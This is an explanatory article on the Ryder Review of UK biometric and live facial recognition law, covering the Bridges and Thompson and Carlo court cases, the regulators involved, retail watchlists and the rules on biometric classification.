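# The Ryder Review on gaps in UK biometric and facial recognition law

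## How the Review was made and which laws it examined

In *The Ryder Review* (2022), the barrister Matthew Ryder concluded that the law of England and Wales does not adequately govern biometric data. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can identify them, such as a fingerprint or a digital template of a face. Ryder found that the rules were fragmented and unclear and had not kept up with the technology. He considered the problem most urgent for live facial recognition (LFR), software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of faces in near real time.

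Ryder, then a QC and now a KC, is a senior barrister at Matrix Chambers in London. The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned the Review in January 2020 and published it in June 2022. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society.

### Origin and method

The idea for the Review came from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. In July 2019 its report, *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2019), criticised the government's Biometrics Strategy, which had appeared five years after ministers first promised it. The committee thought it was hardly a strategy, because it left newer biometrics without legislation. It asked the government to follow Scotland's example and commission an independent review of the biometric data that the existing statute, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, did not cover,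 then consult the public and legislate. After six months without an answer, the Institute took up the proposal itself. The committee published the government's response, *Work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2021), only in March 2021, a month after Ryder's last interview.

Police had meanwhile begun to use live facial recognition on crowds. The Metropolitan Police deployed it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, and South Wales Police began a longer pilot the same year. That pilot led to the leading case on the subject, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal ruled against the force while the Review was under way.

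Ryder worked with a second barrister, a trainee barrister and a consultant on data ethics. A seven-member advisory board added expertise in genetics, internet law, information systems, criminology and digital policy. The Institute funded the Review but, Ryder writes, never sought to direct it. The team read legal, policy and technical literature from the UK, the EU and the United States. Between September 2020 and February 2021, it also interviewed 24 people, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The interviewees included Home Office ministers, the commissioners then responsible for biometrics and surveillance cameras, and people from the Metropolitan Police, West Midlands Police, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, the data protection regulator) and the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch.

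Companies engaged much less with the Review, so it deals mainly with the police and other public bodies. No company appears on the published list of interviewees, and neither does South Wales Police, although the list names only people who agreed to speak on the record. The BBC's *New biometrics laws urgently needed, review finds* reported that no witness thought the legal framework fit for purpose. This agreement is notable because the witnesses included police officers and ministers, but they were only 24 people with a professional interest in the subject, so it does not show what police forces think, still less what the public thinks. The Review bases its account of the law on statutes and judgments that anyone can check, rather than on the witnesses' views.

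The Ada Lovelace Institute published its own policy report at the same time as the Review, and readers sometimes confuse the two. The policy report also drew on a citizens' council of 50 members of the public. The Institute's *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022) sets out the Institute's demands rather than Ryder's recommendations.

The Review covers England and Wales. Several of the laws it examines, including the Human Rights Act and the data protection statutes, apply across the UK, but Scotland has its own biometrics commissioner under a 2020 Act.

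### Biometric data and how LFR works

Ryder starts from the definition of biometric data in the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the version of the EU's data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit. The data must concern a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, result from "specific technical processing", and allow or confirm the unique identification of that person. The ICO treats the second requirement as the decisive one. On that reading, a photograph of a face is ordinary personal data until software measures the facial features.

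Behaviour, such as the way a person walks or types, is the newer part of the definition. The former Biometrics Commissioner told the Review that including it greatly widened the older idea of biometrics. Identification does not have to be certain. The then Forensic Science Regulator warned that no biometric identifies anyone absolutely, and the courts have accepted identification "with some accuracy".

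In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal described how LFR worked in South Wales:

1. Police compile a watchlist, the set of faces that the system will search for, mostly from custody photographs. The software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features.
2. A camera on a van or a pole films people as they pass.
3. The software picks out each face in the footage and makes a template of it in the same way.
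4. It compares that template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score for each comparison.
5. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures by eye.
6. If the officer believes they show the same person, colleagues nearby may stop that person to talk and, where a statute allows it, search or arrest them.

A low threshold produces more false alerts, and a high one misses more people on the watchlist. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but most systems let the user change it.

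On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police parked a van with facial recognition cameras in Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff, from 8am to 4pm. Its watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Across about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, almost all belonging to people of no interest to the police.

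The system deleted the templates of passers-by immediately. South Wales Police kept images linked to an alert for up to 24 hours, and ordinary camera footage and match reports for 31 days. Practice today looks much the same to passers-by. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide for the public, describes a camera on a van or lamppost, warning signs, and immediate deletion of data for anyone not on the watchlist. Police also use retrospective facial recognition after an incident as part of an investigation, according to the government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

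Faces and fingerprints are both on view, and police can record either without taking an intimate sample. The Court of Appeal distinguished them because live facial recognition can take biometric data from very large numbers of people without their cooperation or even their knowledge.

### The DNA database as a warning

Ryder opens the Review with a case from 1998, when police inadvertently kept the DNA sample of a man acquitted of burglary, although the law required them to destroy it. The sample later linked him to a rape, and a court convicted him. Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that let police take DNA and fingerprints in a wide range of circumstances and keep them almost indefinitely.

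Within a few years the UK had the largest DNA database in the world. It held data on people who had never been charged, including children, and young Black men were heavily over-represented. Legal challenges failed in the British courts, including the House of Lords, then the highest court, but succeeded in 2008 at the European Court of Human Rights in *S and Marper v United Kingdom*. The judges held that the database violated the right to respect for private life, and that states collecting such data need clear, detailed rules on how long they keep it, who may see it and how they destroy it. Parliament acted on the judgment in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, eleven years after the original law.

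Ryder fears that what happened with DNA will happen again with facial images. The comparison is persuasive on the politics, because in 2001 the obvious benefit of catching offenders won the argument, and the effect on everyone else in the database received proper attention only later. The legal parallel is weaker, because the DNA database held innocent people's data for years, whereas live facial recognition discards most of what it collects within moments. The 2001 law was also an Act of Parliament that allowed too much, so the episode is a warning about badly drafted legislation at least as much as about missing legislation.

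### The laws that apply

POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, notes that no single Act governs biometric data and that none deals specifically with how police should use facial recognition. The Home Office calls the current requirements a "vast patchwork" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), and has promised a statute in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Until Parliament passes one, police continue to work under older, more general laws.

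| Source of law | What it covers here | To whom it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Respect for private life (Article 8) | Public authorities |
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Collection, use and storage of personal data | Public bodies and companies, with separate rules for police and for intelligence services |
| Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 | Suspects' fingerprints, samples and photographs | Police |
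| Terrorism Act 2000 | Fingerprints and samples from people stopped at ports and borders | Police and other authorised officers |
| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Bulk sets of personal data | Intelligence services |
| Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 | Retention of DNA and fingerprints, surveillance cameras, biometrics in schools | Police, local authorities, schools |
| Equality Act 2010 | Discrimination, and the public sector equality duty | Employers, service providers and public bodies; the duty falls on public bodies |
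| Common law | Gathering and storing information for policing | Police |

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to private life, and the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to breach that right. In *Bridges* the High Court held that police interfere with private life when they capture and process biometric data "even momentarily", and the Court of Appeal agreed. An interference can still be lawful if it passes two tests. It must first be "in accordance with the law", which means it must rest on rules that people can find, that have foreseeable effects, and that are tight enough to prevent arbitrary use. South Wales Police failed this test in 2020.

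The interference must also be "necessary in a democratic society". To decide this, a court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved it, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

Data protection law is more detailed. Under the UK GDPR, anyone who processes personal data must do so lawfully, fairly and openly, for a stated purpose, and use no more data than that purpose needs. They must also keep the data accurate and secure, and hold them for no longer than necessary. The regulation gives extra protection to special category data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances, such as for health care or for reasons of substantial public interest. Biometric data fall into that category only when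 they are processed to identify someone uniquely.

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs how the police process personal data for law enforcement, and uses the equivalent term "sensitive processing". Without the person's consent, a force may carry out sensitive processing only if it is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, it meets one of a list of further conditions (such as the exercise of a function that the law gives the police), and the force has an appropriate policy document. Under the ICO's guidance, which Ryder cites, "strictly necessary" means that the processing must meet a pressing social need that the police cannot reasonably meet by less intrusive means. South Wales Police argued that scanning passers-by was not sensitive processing, but the High Court held that it was, so the strict test covers everyone who walks past the camera as well as the people on the watchlist.

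The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows police to take fingerprints, DNA samples and photographs from suspects. Since the 2012 Act amended it, police must destroy fingerprints and DNA profiles unless a specific provision allows them to be kept. If police charge someone with a qualifying offence and no conviction follows, they may keep the material for three years, and a judge can extend that to five. After a conviction for a qualifying offence, they may keep it indefinitely. They must destroy the DNA sample itself once they have a profile from it.

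Those destruction rules do not cover custody photographs, the main source of watchlists. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police could not keep innocent people's custody images indefinitely. Forces were still doing so seven years later, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, even though they were supposed to review the images every six years.

The Protection of Freedoms Act also created a Biometrics Commissioner to oversee police use of DNA and fingerprints, and a Surveillance Camera Commissioner to promote a code of practice on cameras. One person has held both posts since 2021. The Act also covers schools, some of which use facial recognition to let pupils pay for lunch. A school must tell parents before it processes a child's biometric data and get consent from at least one of them. If the child objects, the school must stop, even if a parent has consented,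 and offer a reasonable alternative. None of the police statutes gives the person concerned a similar right to refuse.

The Equality Act prohibits both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. A face-matching system that makes more mistakes with women or Black people could discriminate indirectly. The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies to give "due regard" to equality when they make decisions. The duty applies to how they decide and does not guarantee a result, but they cannot delegate it, so a police force cannot simply accept a supplier's assurance that its software is unbiased.

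None of these statutes expressly authorises LFR. Police rely instead on a common-law power, which the courts recognise without an Act of Parliament, to obtain and store information for policing. The High Court held in *Bridges* that this power extends to scanning the public with LFR cameras, and that police may compile watchlists under it and under the 1984 Act. Ryder writes that the Court of Appeal found the same power. However, the Court of Appeal did not have to decide whether the power existed, because both sides accepted by then that it did, and the judges ruled on its limits.

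## Whether the rules on police facial recognition are clear enough

Ryder accepts that the police have a power to use live facial recognition, but argues that no rule with enough legal force sets out when, where and against whom they may use it. He relies mainly on *Bridges*, which he treats as proof that the existing framework is inadequate, and argues that only a statute and a binding code of practice can fix it. The Metropolitan Police disagree and say a force can supply the missing rules itself by publishing a good enough policy. In April 2026 the High Court found the Met's policy lawful.

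### What the Court of Appeal decided in Bridges

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner living in Cardiff, was near the cameras in Queen Street in December 2017, and again on 27 March 2018, when he joined a protest outside a defence exhibition at the city's Motorpoint Arena. He was on neither watchlist. With support from Liberty, he brought a claim against South Wales Police in October 2018, and the High Court rejected all of it a year later. He appealed on five grounds, and on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three.

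Most importantly, the judges found that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition (LFR) was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires. They accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be. They rejected the force's comparison of LFR with ordinary photography and CCTV because the technology was new, it processed the faces of large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police, the data counted as sensitive, and the processing was automated. They placed LFR between *S and Marper*, the DNA database case, and *R (Catt) v Association of Chief Police Officers* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed police to keep records of a peace campaigner's attendance at public demonstrations.

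The Court of Appeal examined the three layers of rules that had satisfied the High Court: the Data Protection Act, the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and the force's own policies. None of them settled who the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras.

Under the force's privacy assessment, a watchlist could include suspects, people wanted on warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought the last category could cover anyone in whom the police were interested. A later assessment by the same force left it out. As for where LFR could be used, the force could show only that it had used it at events "from high volume music and sporting events to indoor arenas", which did not limit where it could use it in future. One limit the judges gave as an example was to require reasonable grounds for thinking that people on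 the watchlist would be at the location.

The High Court had made some allowance because the use of facial recognition was a trial and the policies might improve. The Court of Appeal found this "a little curious", since an interference is either in accordance with the law or not.

Bridges also successfully challenged the force's data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation must identify the risks of its data processing and explain how it will deal with them. South Wales Police had assumed in its assessment that LFR complied with Article 8. It did not, so the assessment had missed the risks of giving officers so much discretion.

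His third success was on the public sector equality duty. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the judges had no clear evidence that it was. The High Court had been reassured that an officer checks every match, but the Court of Appeal pointed out that people also misidentify strangers, and that the duty concerns what a public body investigates before it acts.

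Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges weighed the potentially great benefits of LFR against its effect on him, which they considered negligible. His lawyers asked them to count everyone else who had walked past the cameras. They refused, partly because his claim concerned only his own rights, and partly because an impact of little weight "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". Liberty told Ryder that this misunderstood how LFR intrudes on crowds and groups. The judges left some room for Liberty's argument, since they thought a challenge to a general policy might require a court to weigh the effect on everyone. They also noted that they did not strictly need to decide the point, because they had already found the use of LFR unlawful. Bridges also lost on a narrow ground about a policy document required by the 2018 Act, which came into force after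 both deployments.

South Wales Police did not seek to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020).

Ryder asked all his witnesses about the judgment and was surprised that some, including government ministers, believed the court had approved the force's use of LFR. He traces this to two mistakes. Some witnesses reasoned that because the police had a common-law power, using it must be lawful. Others thought that South Wales Police had not "broken" any law. Ryder is right that both are mistakes, and he worries that ministers who do not know what the court found wrong are badly placed to write a law that fixes it. However, the judges found particular defects in one force's rules, and did not hold that police could never use LFR under existing law.

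### Codes, guidance and regulators

By the time Ryder reported, national bodies had produced a good deal of guidance on LFR. He objects mainly to its legal status.

| Document | Issued by | Effect on police in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance Camera Code of Practice (revised 2022) | Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval | Chief officers must have regard to it. A breach does not in itself make them liable, but a court may take into account a failure to have regard to it |
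| Authorised professional practice on LFR (2022) | College of Policing, the professional body for police | Discretionary |
| *Facing the Camera* (2020) | Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Advice |
| Opinion on police use of LFR (2019) | Information Commissioner | Indicates how the ICO may enforce data protection law |
| A force's own LFR policy | Each force | Sets the rules for that force, which can revise them |

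The College of Policing's document is probably the most detailed of these, in Ryder's view. It recommends that an officer of at least superintendent rank, other than the one commanding the operation, authorise each deployment in writing. It also covers the equality duty and advises forces to assess the effect on local communities. Forces do not have to follow it, though, and Ryder regards it as a stopgap. The revised Surveillance Camera Code advises chief officers to set up an authorisation process and criteria for using it, but mentions biometric technology only twice.

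Ryder prefers the Scottish model. Police in Scotland "must comply" with the code drawn up by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. If they do not, the commissioner can issue a compliance notice, and ignoring the notice is contempt of court.

The regulators in England and Wales have less power or a narrower remit. Despite the title, the Biometrics Commissioner has no duty to review how police use facial images. The commissioner can comment on facial recognition in reports to the Home Secretary but cannot order a force to delete a watchlist image. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner has no powers of inspection or enforcement. The ICO has enforcement powers, including the power to fine, and told Ryder that it was competent to regulate biometrics. Other witnesses doubted this because its remit covers almost everything that involves data and its focus on individual privacy could lead it to overlook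 effects on groups.

Police officers told Ryder that they found it hard to know whom to ask for advice. Suzanne Shale, who chaired the advisory London Policing Ethics Panel, described "regulatory confusion" about who was competent to look at the issues. Within the Home Office, one minister was in charge of biometrics and another was in charge of facial matching. In 2018 the Home Secretary set up a board to oversee police use of facial images and new biometrics. It last met in September 2019, and none of Ryder's witnesses mentioned it.

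The government had already combined the two commissioner posts. In June 2022, just as the Review went to press, it proposed to dissolve the combined office and divide its work, potentially between the ICO and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of covert surveillance powers. Ryder feared that biometrics would lose a specialist voice. The office survived, and commentators on the 2026 case were still citing the commissioner's views on the future of LFR.

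Two barristers who gave evidence, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, raised a problem that better guidance would not solve. Under the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act, people can usually sue only after a breach. Bridges waited more than two and a half years after the day in Queen Street for a court to rule that the force had acted unlawfully. Ryder therefore wants the law to require forces, before they use the technology, to publish assessments of its effect on equality and privacy, assess its accuracy, and consider whether using it is necessary and proportionate.

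### The Metropolitan Police policy and Thompson and Carlo

Lindsey Chiswick, then the Metropolitan Police's director of security, told Ryder that guidance on live facial recognition would be enough for an adequate legal framework. Few of his witnesses agreed, but there is a serious argument for her position. Article 8 requires clear rules but does not require Parliament to write them. Lord Sumption said in *Catt* that police work involves too many different situations for any law to codify completely. In *Bridges* the High Court considered it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to specify which offences could put someone on a watchlist, or how sensitive the software should be, and the Court of Appeal did not reverse it on that point. A force can also revise a faulty policy in months, while Parliament took eleven years to correct the DNA law.

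The courts tested this argument in a case against the Metropolitan Police. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black man who volunteers with a youth charity, as he left London Bridge station after a shift on 23 February 2024. They told him he was a "wanted man". The software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, joined his claim and argued that live facial recognition discourages people from attending protests.

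The force had already planned to review its policy, and it accepted that some passages could seem more permissive than it intended. After Thompson and Carlo sued, it asked the court to pause the case while it rewrote those passages, as the barrister Hannah Slarks recounts in Panopticon's *AI and Policing*. Panopticon is the blog of 11KBW, the chambers of two of the barristers who represented the police. The claimants challenged only the new version, so the court judged rules that took effect on 11 September 2024, after police had stopped Thompson.

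The claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) was narrow, according to the High Court's official summary. Thompson and Carlo argued that the police policy on LFR left officers too much discretion, and so lacked the clarity required by Article 8 and by Articles 10 and 11, which protect freedom of expression and assembly. They accepted that the police had power to use LFR, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or object to LFR at major public events as such. Both sides agreed that the test was the same under all three articles. An important question was whether the policy had adequate safeguards against arbitrary decisions, which Lord Bingham had defined in an earlier case as decisions based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

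The policy allows LFR in three situations:

1. at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be;
2. in protective security operations, such as those for major events or critical infrastructure;
3. where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place.

The argument centred on crime hotspots. The policy lists five categories of people who can go on a watchlist for hotspot deployments, each tied to types of offence or to court orders. To find the hotspots, the force divides London into a grid of small hexagons and scores each one on three years of crime data. Hexagons in the top 25% for their local command area qualify. The police also use "operational experience", which the claimants said was too subjective. The claimants also argued that parts of the policy could justify LFR in more than half of London.

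Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They read "operational experience" as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, applied together with crime data, rather than an individual officer's hunch. They relied on the combined effect of the limits on purpose, place and watchlist, and on the requirement that senior officers authorise each deployment and consider its proportionality, including the risk of deterring lawful protest. The size of the area was not decisive, because a power can be broad without being arbitrary. The judges found that the policy dealt with the defects identified in *Bridges*, and that LFR had not become materially more intrusive since then. Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition* quotes their conclusion that the policy provides "an adequate indication of the circumstances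 in which LFR will be used".

The reasoning on clarity is convincing. A Londoner who reads the policy can learn far more about who the police are looking for, and why they chose a place, than anyone in Cardiff could in 2017. But clear rules are not necessarily restrictive. Because the force ranks hexagons against others in the same command area, even a command area with little crime will always have hotspots.

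Starkey (2026) reported for GB News on the day of the judgment that an appeal was planned, in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*. Thompson later confirmed that he intended to appeal. The case would go to the Court of Appeal, which decided *Bridges*.

### What the ruling left undecided

William Page, who teaches law at the University of Birmingham, argues on the media law blog Inforrm that the ruling has supported wider use of LFR although it answered only a small part of the legal question. The judges did not consider whether the force needs LFR for the offences on its list, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate.

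They also said little about discrimination. The claimants suggested that the policy could concentrate LFR in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live, but brought no claim under the equality duty, on which Bridges had succeeded. The policy says that authorising officers "should consider" the effect on protected groups, but Page doubts that this would stop police from choosing locations in a discriminatory way. He calls the omission a missed opportunity.

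There was also evidence that police might have used the same watchlist at two locations, although they are supposed to compile a new one for each deployment. The court accepted that this may have happened but treated it as a question about how officers applied the policy, which the claim did not cover. It also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, calling the issue speculation. Page thinks the force will have to amend a policy written mainly for mobile deployments as LFR spreads to fixed cameras.

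As Page acknowledges, most of these gaps come from how the claimants chose to argue the case, so the judges can hardly be blamed for them. The point about watchlists is more awkward for the police, because if a court approves a policy for its safeguards, it matters whether officers follow them, and a challenge to the policy's wording does not test that.

### Whether the law requires a statute

The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* did not require a new Act of Parliament. It adopted the established principle that the rules "need not be statutory", as long as they operate within a framework of law and can be enforced. It held that a force's local policies can count as "law" for Article 8 if the force publishes them, and cited a European case that had accepted a secure hospital's own policy on isolating patients. The judges said it was not for them to decide whether the rules should be national or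 local, but added that consistency between forces might be "prudent" and that the Home Secretary could amend the Surveillance Camera Code to achieve it. The Ryder Review describes this as a recommendation of national consistency, which is stronger than what the judges wrote.

His other main authority, *S and Marper*, does not provide the missing support. The European Court of Human Rights stressed the need for clear, detailed rules, but it decided the case on proportionality and left open whether the British statute was clear enough.

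Ryder's strongest conclusion was that, under the law as it stood in 2022, police could not use live facial recognition in a way that respected people's rights. *Bridges* did not establish this, because a force can fix the defects found in South Wales by writing a better policy. Since *Thompson and Carlo*, it has also been hard to defend Ryder's conclusion by arguing that the rules are unclear, at least for the Metropolitan Police and unless an appeal succeeds.

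The rest of Ryder's case is about how police powers ought to be controlled, which the 2026 judgment barely addresses. The High Court examined one force's policy, and its ruling does not show whether other forces' rules are as good. Essex Police, for example, ran an LFR operation in Brentwood in May 2026. Detective Chief Superintendent Chris Todd of West Midlands Police told Ryder that officers wanted consistency between forces, which separate policies cannot guarantee. The Metropolitan Police could also loosen its policy without a vote in Parliament, just as it tightened the old one, and someone would then have to go to court again to challenge it. These are good political reasons for legislation, which the government has since promised, but they do not make it legally necessary.

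A finding that the rules are clear also does not settle whether the police may use LFR as widely as those rules allow. In *Catt* the Supreme Court accepted the legal framework for the police database and found for the police. Four years later the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping the campaigner's data had been disproportionate. Neither *Bridges* nor *Thompson and Carlo* weighed the effect of a general LFR policy on everyone whose face the cameras scan.

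## Private use, and sorting people without identifying them

Edward Bridges and Shaun Thompson could both rely on Article 8 because the police ran the cameras. A supermarket customer usually cannot, because the Human Rights Act generally places duties on public authorities, not companies. Ryder called this a potential gap in biometric regulation. He found another in data protection law, which gives biometric data special protection only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. A company that uses the same kind of data to judge a person's age, mood or suitability for a job may face much weaker rules.

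### Shops and employers

The Human Rights Act has some indirect effect on companies because, as Ryder notes, judges may develop the law between private parties so that it stays consistent with human rights. Companies must also comply with data protection law and the Equality Act's ban on discrimination, but they do not generally owe the public sector equality duty, on which Bridges won. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page (2026) imagines someone who passes a police LFR van on the way to a Sainsbury's that also uses the technology. Both systems scan the same face, but if one wrongly flags that person, the available remedies depend on who was operating it.

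Ryder's main retail example is the Co-op, which was using LFR in 18 shops to reduce theft and abuse of staff. The supplier, Facewatch, built its watchlists from people its clients had reported. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), an unsigned blog post, describes the process based on Big Brother Watch's 2022 complaint to the ICO. Shop staff upload a photograph and a short account of the incident. Facewatch then shares the entry with other subscribers within a radius that the complaint put at eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. Staff need a reasonable suspicion but no police report or charge, and nobody tells the person concerned.

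The reasons for listing someone included "urban explorer" and "other". In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal objected to a similarly open category on a police watchlist, but it relied on Article 8. Ryder feared that private watchlists could discriminate because no specific rules govern how companies compile them. He cited the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which installed facial recognition in hundreds of stores over eight years, mostly in poorer, non-white areas, and stopped in 2020 after Reuters investigated.

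British retailers have since expanded their use of the technology. Sainsbury's planned to take Facewatch from just over 55 stores to as many as 200 by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). The company says 90% of the people the system identified did not come back, though that figure does not show whether they stole elsewhere. Tesco intends to use retrospective facial recognition, which does not scan people live, in 3,000 stores, according to *Daily Mail* (2026), Big Brother Watch's note on that newspaper's report.

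Ryder was also concerned about employers, particularly after the pandemic moved much work onto video calls. The accountancy firm PwC had developed a facial recognition tool to check whether finance staff working from home had left their screens. The union Unison reported growing use of biometrics for timekeeping and sickness absence, and in a poll by another union, Prospect, 80% of workers were uncomfortable with camera monitoring. But the Trades Union Congress found that only a small proportion of workers had experienced biometrics, so Ryder was warning of a trend rather than describing a common practice. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters argued that employers would find such intrusive technology harder to justify for everyday commercial purposes than the police would for public safety.

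Ryder had meant to give companies as much attention as public bodies, but his witnesses knew less about private use and researchers had written less about it. In Recommendation 10, he therefore called for further work on the private sector, especially on the workplace and on collaboration with the police. He still thought a new statute should cover companies and give them duties similar to those of public authorities. His examples justify including companies in some form, but they are mostly press reports and union surveys, and offer little guidance on what a small shop or employer should have to do.

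### Police access to private systems

The difference between the two sets of rules matters most when police and companies work together. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that the managers of the King's Cross estate, a large private development in London, had been using facial recognition for two years to track thousands of people. After initial denials, it emerged that the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police had supplied the company with images of people they were interested in. A *Guardian* report that Ryder cites put the number at seven. The managers said they had used the system to help the police fight crime and had deleted all the data. The ICO opened an investigation in August 2019 but had published no findings when Ryder reported almost three years later.

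Ryder mentions similar partnerships in Sheffield and in Manchester, where the system produced one positive match from 15 million samples. The City of London Police also wanted to add LFR to a security network that lets officers take control of privately owned cameras.

Such arrangements can let the police avoid limits on their own use of LFR. The Metropolitan Police's rules on locations and watchlists do not apply to a shop's camera or to a list its staff have compiled, yet the police may receive the results. The College of Policing's 2022 guidance expressly excluded collaboration with companies. Ryder accepted that these partnerships may be lawful, but argued that lax rules for companies would undermine the safeguards on the police.

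Article 8 and Part 3 of the Data Protection Act still govern what the police do with the information they receive, but the police can avoid responsibility for the earlier decisions to scan a particular place and to put a particular person on a list. Ryder wanted a code of practice to allow collaboration only when those involved could show that it was necessary, that they would share no more data than was proportionate, and that the types of data were clear. These conditions came from the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office. The group had also warned that a supplier could use data from a joint operation to train its own software.

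The issue has become more pressing since 2022. In July 2026 Facewatch said it would start alerting the police, in an average of four seconds, when its cameras matched one of the "most serious offenders" (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). On 23 October it began testing Facewatch Live, a free service that turns shops' incident reports, CCTV footage and witness statements into case files for the police, according to SmarterArticles. The company would not say which forces, or how many, were taking part, so the public cannot check what rules those forces follow.

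### When the purpose is not identification

Suppose a shop has a camera over its entrance. In the morning, software compares each customer's face with a watchlist of suspected thieves. In the afternoon, the manager turns off the watchlist and uses the same camera to estimate customers' ages and moods, so a screen can show them suitable advertisements.

| Legal protection | Morning: matching faces to a watchlist | Afternoon: estimating age or mood |
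|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UK GDPR duties, such as fairness, openness and a stated purpose | Apply | Apply if the data relate to an identifiable person |
| Special category protection for biometric data | Applies, because the purpose is to identify people uniquely | Probably does not apply, on Ryder's reading |
| Extra rules on criminal offence data | Apply to allegations on the watchlist | Do not normally apply |
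| Equality Act ban on discrimination | Applies | Applies |
| Human Rights Act and public sector equality duty | Do not generally bind the shop | Do not generally bind the shop |

The answer in the second row could determine whether the afternoon's use is lawful. Preventing crime can qualify as a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds for processing special category data. Choosing an advertisement almost certainly would not, so if the data are special category, the shop would probably need each customer's explicit consent. Otherwise it has to satisfy only the ordinary rules. Information about ethnic origin or health is special category data in its own right, so the stricter rules would apply if the software sorted people by either.

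Ryder thought this distinction between identifying and classifying people was wrong because classification can do as much harm. An employer, for example, might use biometric analysis to judge job applicants without needing to identify them. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded border project, tried to detect lying from travellers' faces. Ryder compared the problem to an earlier mistake, when lawmakers protected communications metadata, such as who contacted whom, much less than the content of messages. Recommendation 2 is that the new statute should cover both identification and classification, and he wanted equal safeguards for each. The EU's data protection authorities had gone further, calling for a ban on using biometrics to categorise people by protected characteristics such as race. Ryder did not have enough evidence to support such a ban.

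The ICO read the law more broadly than Ryder did. The guidance he quotes required organisations to follow the special category rules if they used biometrics to learn something about a person, make a decision about them or "treat them differently in any way". That would include showing them different advertisements. Ryder found the guidance helpful but doubted it would survive a legal challenge, because the UK GDPR refers to processing "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, and a company could argue that guessing a customer's mood is a different purpose. His reading fits the wording better, and a regulator's guidance cannot change that wording. Even if a court held that making any face template for comparison counted as identification, he thought some methods of classification would still fall outside the rule.

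Recommendation 2 might not close the gap completely either. Ryder wanted to keep the existing definition of biometric data, which covers only data capable of identifying someone, so a statute that used it might not cover software that estimates age without producing such data. It is also hard to defend applying the same safeguards to every kind of classification, since choosing an advertisement affects a person far less than rejecting a job application. Few of Ryder's witnesses had thought about classification, so he had little evidence on where to draw the line. Safeguards that depended on the consequences for the person would address the harm he describes more directly.

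### Whether data protection law is enough

Data protection law already applies to companies, so an obvious reply to Ryder is that regulators need only enforce it. The ICO argued in *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that this law "must remain central" to the governance of biometrics, although the consultation concerned law enforcement. The law also gives individuals useful rights, such as the right to a copy of their data. According to SmarterArticles, staff at a Home Bargains store ordered Ian Clayton, a retired man from Chester, to leave in February 2026. He used this right to discover that the facial recognition system had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident, but only after the shop had thrown him out.

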